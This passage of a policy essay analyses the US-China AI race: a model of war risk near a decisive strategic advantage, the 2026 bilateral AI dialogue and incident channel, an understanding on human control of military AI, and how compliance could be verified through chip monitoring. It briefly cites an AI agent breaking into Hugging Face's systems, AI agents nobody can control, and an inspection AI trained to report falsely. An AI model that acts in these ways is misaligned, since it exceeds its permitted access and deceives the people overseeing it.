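| The leader gains slowly | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| The leader is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| The follower thinks there is a 30% chance of that | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| The advantage is certain, but war would be nuclear | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.10 |

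The follower has reason to fight only in the second row. The leader might promise to leave the follower with 0.4, but nothing would make the leader keep that promise once it could take 0.9. Peace holds in the third row because of doubt, and in the fourth because of the fear of nuclear war.

Nuclear deterrence could still fail in two ways. First, some leaders might think that living under a rival's control was worse than ruin, which would push f below −0.1. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Second, the follower might expect to lose its deterrent, because some analysts think superintelligence could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence.

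Fearon doubts that AI would make nuclear weapons obsolete, arguing in an essay for a 2025 RAND collection that countries could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues cite him among the sceptics who point out that even a brilliant design must be procured and produced. That is a good reason to think a country would not lose its deterrent overnight. But a government that merely feared losing its weapons might be quicker to fire them in a crisis, or might let machines decide when to launch. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, nicknamed the "dead hand", to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

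A follower could also attack earlier, to stop the leader's AI programme before it produced anything decisive. Rendall and colleagues, drawing on a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, argue that this would be difficult. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looked harmless. Many leaders would also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they saw it.

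History mostly supports the doubters. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States while only the Americans had the bomb. American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. The countries whose nuclear sites have been bombed, including Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. However, Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to keep Soviet missiles off the island. They think the risk would be greatest if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly.

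Taiwan is a less direct target. Its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's, and Beijing claims the island. But a blockade or an invasion would not switch off chips already in American data centres. If American compute was doubling every year and Taiwan's output stopped completely, then a year later the United States would have half the compute it had expected, but still as much as when the output stopped. Losing Taiwan would hardly delay an American project that was a few months from success. It would matter much more in a contest that Beijing expected to last ten years, though Chinese developers would also lose a source of chips.

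### Whether the danger depends on who leads

The war formula, like the race model, has no term for nationality. The values of w, d and f might still differ depending on which country was behind.

The United States would probably be more dangerous to China if China led in AI than China would be to the United States if the United States led. The United States has several times as many nuclear warheads as China and can strike from bases around the world, so its leaders might rate their chances in a war higher. Some of them also believe that AI will decide everything. Bessent's view that nothing else would matter if China pulled away implies a very low f. Chinese leaders seem less convinced that superintelligence is coming, so an American lead might alarm them less.

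An American lead also creates a danger, because China has fewer nuclear weapons to hide and so would have reason to worry about its deterrent sooner than the United States would.

American progress is easier to see than Chinese progress because American companies publish test results and sell shares to the public, and their staff talk to journalists. Beijing would notice a growing American lead early and could check that it was still modest. Washington would have less information about a Chinese lead, and might imagine one that didn't exist or discover a real one suddenly. Secrecy could protect a leader for a while, since a rival won't attack a project it doesn't know about, but the rival would be more frightened when it found out.

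How fast the lead grows probably affects the risk of war more than which country has it. If one country suddenly took the lead, present attitudes suggest that the risk of attack would be somewhat higher with China ahead, because the United States would be a stronger and more frightened follower than China would be. The evidence for this is thin, and Washington could reduce the extra risk by reacting more calmly. Widening the American lead as quickly as possible also carries a risk, because it moves Beijing from the first row of the table towards the second.

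### The Washington summit

American and Chinese officials discussed AI and trade in September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks. By the end of the three-day summit, the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

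The White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue". President Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

Trump told reporters that the talks would not slow American companies, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also ruled out sharing much technology with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

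Some have compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". Berkowitz points out that neither government has explained which incidents would be serious enough to use it or what each would have to tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent has suggested that future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak, *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*).

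Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree about how serious an incident would have to be for the governments to use the channel. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that got into websites or other systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would count under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, thinks both leaders should be told quickly about any incident that affected the control of nuclear weapons.

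Triolo adds that each government first needs a domestic system that makes AI companies report serious incidents. The US government can't warn China about an accident that an American company hasn't reported. On paper, China is closer to having such a system, though local officials may hide what companies tell them.

Earlier channels between the two countries have failed during crises. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Beijing had suspended several kinds of military talks the previous summer, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. An AI channel might do better if technical staff ran it and used it every month for small incidents, because then a call wouldn't look like a concession.

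### What happened in November

On November 10 Bessent said the next round of the dialogue would cover sharing testing methods and setting up a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Shared methods would be useful even without limits on AI, because each side could then understand the other's warnings.

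Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) paraphrases him. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had gone further and agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

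The military understanding is weak. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, and nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve each attack or only the whole operation (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has said how it would monitor compliance. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had already agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding would cover more operations, but its limits are much less clear.

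Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council agrees with the principle but wants the two sides to define which decisions must stay with people. Otherwise, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations and be involved only in name, for example by approving hundreds of targets an hour.

The next round of the dialogue was due on November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the officials met that day or what they agreed. On November 24, Abiri argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a much bigger step than reporting accidents.

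Trump's position on rules was unclear even that week. He told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he also said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

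### Beijing's reply to Amodei and its own proposals

In his September essay, Amodei proposed a slowdown and also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines, and to prevent smuggling and remote access. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI".

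Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, objected to saying that AI decides the future of civilisation, because that description turns a commercial company into "strategic infrastructure".

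Xiang is right that when the same person asks a government to join a slowdown and threatens to cut off its chips, the government has reason to think the request is meant to support the cutoff. But none of these objections addresses Amodei's claim that AI is becoming dangerous. The commerce ministry also treated his essay as American policy, although he was one executive and could not offer Beijing a bargain, since the US president had rejected a slowdown.

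China's proposals for AI governance centre on the United Nations. After the Washington summit, a foreign ministry spokesman said China wanted the UN to be the main channel for a "fair and equitable" system of AI governance, with the American dialogue as one route among others (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). China had set out principles in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation with headquarters in Shanghai.

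These proposals are mainly about who writes the rules and who gets access to the technology. They don't limit capability or provide a way to inspect developers. They also suit a country that is behind, because most UN members would like cheaper access to AI and fewer export controls. Trump's remark in Shenzhen suggests that Washington won't accept a UN system with real powers. The bilateral talks are therefore the more promising route for now, although they leave out everyone else who would suffer from an accident.

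### Whether the side ahead will bargain

Anthropic expects a large American lead to give the United States more influence over AI safety in China. Aschenbrenner hoped the United States could use such a lead to build an international safety system on its own terms. Rendall and colleagues reply that he seemed to assume a great deal. In their view, China would have to stay at peace while the United States built superintelligence, then either give in to pressure or be weak enough for the United States to disarm it with acceptable losses. The United States would also have to want a safety system once it was winning.

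An invented example shows what a larger lead might change. Each country values its own success at 1 and the other's at 0.3. Without an agreement, a leader wins 60% of the time if its lead is narrow and 95% of the time if it is wide. The chance of losing control is 30% with a narrow lead and 20% with a wide one, because the leader can take more care. With an agreement, it is 10%. If nobody loses control, an equal agreement is worth 0.8 to each country, and an unequal one is worth 0.9 to the leader and 0.6 to the follower.

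| Outcome | Value to the leader | Value to the follower |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement, narrow lead | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| No agreement, wide lead | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Equal agreement | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Unequal agreement | 0.81 | 0.54 |

In this example, both countries prefer an equal agreement to none when the lead is narrow. If the lead is wide, the leader rejects equal terms, but both countries would still gain from an agreement that favors the leader.

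The example leaves out the follower's hope of catching up. A country that expects to do so in three years has little reason to accept permanent second place today. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks this already complicates the talks, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. By his reasoning, a much wider gap might help, but only if China thought the gap would last.

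The nuclear record also suggests that countries that are behind resist unequal terms. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it offered to give up its weapons once an international authority controlled atomic energy. Moscow refused to stop its own work first, and tested a bomb three years later. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in land-based ones. China still refuses to join talks on cutting nuclear weapons, arguing that the American and Russian arsenals are much larger than its own.

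One important exception is the 1963 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The United States had more than six times as many warheads at the time. The treaty didn't freeze either side's arsenal, and each side could detect violations from outside the other's territory. Rivals seem able to make narrow agreements that are easy to check even when one is much more powerful than the other.

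The events of 2026 fit the same pattern. Trump refused to slow down because he thought the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". Most evaluators put the gap well below that, so he may be underestimating what an agreement is worth. But he still accepted an incident channel, which concedes very little. Chip controls didn't stop the talks. On November 16 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Beijing objected, but Xi still met Trump three days later. Tighter controls may still ruin cooperation, as Ding fears, on an agreement that requires more of both countries.

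Some useful steps don't require an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The country leading in AI has the same reason to share methods for keeping AI under control, because an accident in its rival's laboratory could hurt both countries. This is as true for China as for the United States, though either might hesitate to share a method that also made models more capable.

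### Whether China would accept limits if it led

A country that is behind in AI gives up little by supporting limits, since they mostly bind others. Xi's calls for human control are therefore poor evidence of what he would do if China were ahead. Beijing could then use Trump's argument that a leader doesn't open up just as easily, and the Chinese developers who now complain about American hegemony would have a lead of their own to protect.

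China's record of keeping its promises is mixed. In 1964, just after testing its first bomb, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and that has remained its declared policy as its arsenal has grown. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack trade secrets to benefit its companies. Such attacks seemed to fall for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. As China grew stronger, its promise to limit how it used a weapon held up better than its promise to give up profitable hacking, though the nuclear promise has not been tested in war.

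The United States has also abandoned arms limits when it was the stronger power. It left the treaty restricting missile defences in 2002, when Russia was too weak to do much about it. If the United States signed an AI agreement while ahead, it might leave in the same way, so China also has reason to doubt that such an agreement would last.

If China took the lead, it would probably keep some of its limits on AI. The Party would still fear that someone could use AI to take its power, so it would want AI to stay under human control, at least in the sense of the Party's control. China would have much less reason to keep supporting equal access for other countries or a strong UN role. An American government that had fallen behind might want the international rules it now rejects, and China would then be the one asking what it would get in return.

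### What verification would require

Verifying compliance with the military understanding would be nearly impossible. A satellite can photograph a missile but can't show whether an officer or a program chose its target. Limits on training powerful models look easier to verify because the training requires large numbers of chips.

Inspectors would first have to count the chips. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could start with factory records and follow each chip to a data centre. Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much power. A hundred thousand chips that each used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, would draw 140 megawatts, as much as a small city.

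They would then have to find out what the chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and that the developer keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors could repeat small parts of the run and check the results against the snapshots. They might not need to take the finished model away, but they would still see things that companies and armies want to keep secret.

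Detection also has to be fast. Suppose a country has 20 large data centres and is breaking the agreement at one of them. Inspectors who check five at random each month have a 25% chance of finding the violation in the first month and a 68% chance of finding it within four. If four months of secret training could produce a decisive strategic advantage, the country would have about a one-in-three chance of training that long undetected. To reduce that chance, inspectors would have to visit more sites or leave monitoring equipment in all of them.

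The two countries would need different checks. If the United States had 11 times as much compute as China, hiding 5% of it would conceal the equivalent of more than half of China's entire supply. China would gain very little by hiding the same share of its own. Beijing would therefore want very strict inspections of the United States if it led. But outsiders already know a good deal about American data centres from company accounts, planning disputes and the press. China's stock is smaller but harder to count, because it includes smuggled chips that are not honestly recorded. If China took the lead with chips it made itself, even a small hidden share could matter, and inspectors would have fewer outside sources to check the official figures against.

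A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, and neither country has readily cooperated with inspectors. The US law implementing the ban on chemical weapons lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. In 2021, China withheld raw data on early Covid-19 patients from the World Health Organization's team.

Counting chips would also become less useful. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell by two-thirds every year, a project that took 100,000 chips at first would take about 11,000 after two years and 1,200 after four. An agreement based on counting chips could give safety researchers a few more years, but it couldn't prevent dangerous models permanently.

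AI might help with inspections. A system that both sides trusted could examine secret records, report only whether a country had kept to the agreement, and then delete what it had read. Each side would want to be sure that the other had not trained the system to give false reports. That would be harder to check for the country with the weaker AI, whether it was the United States or China.
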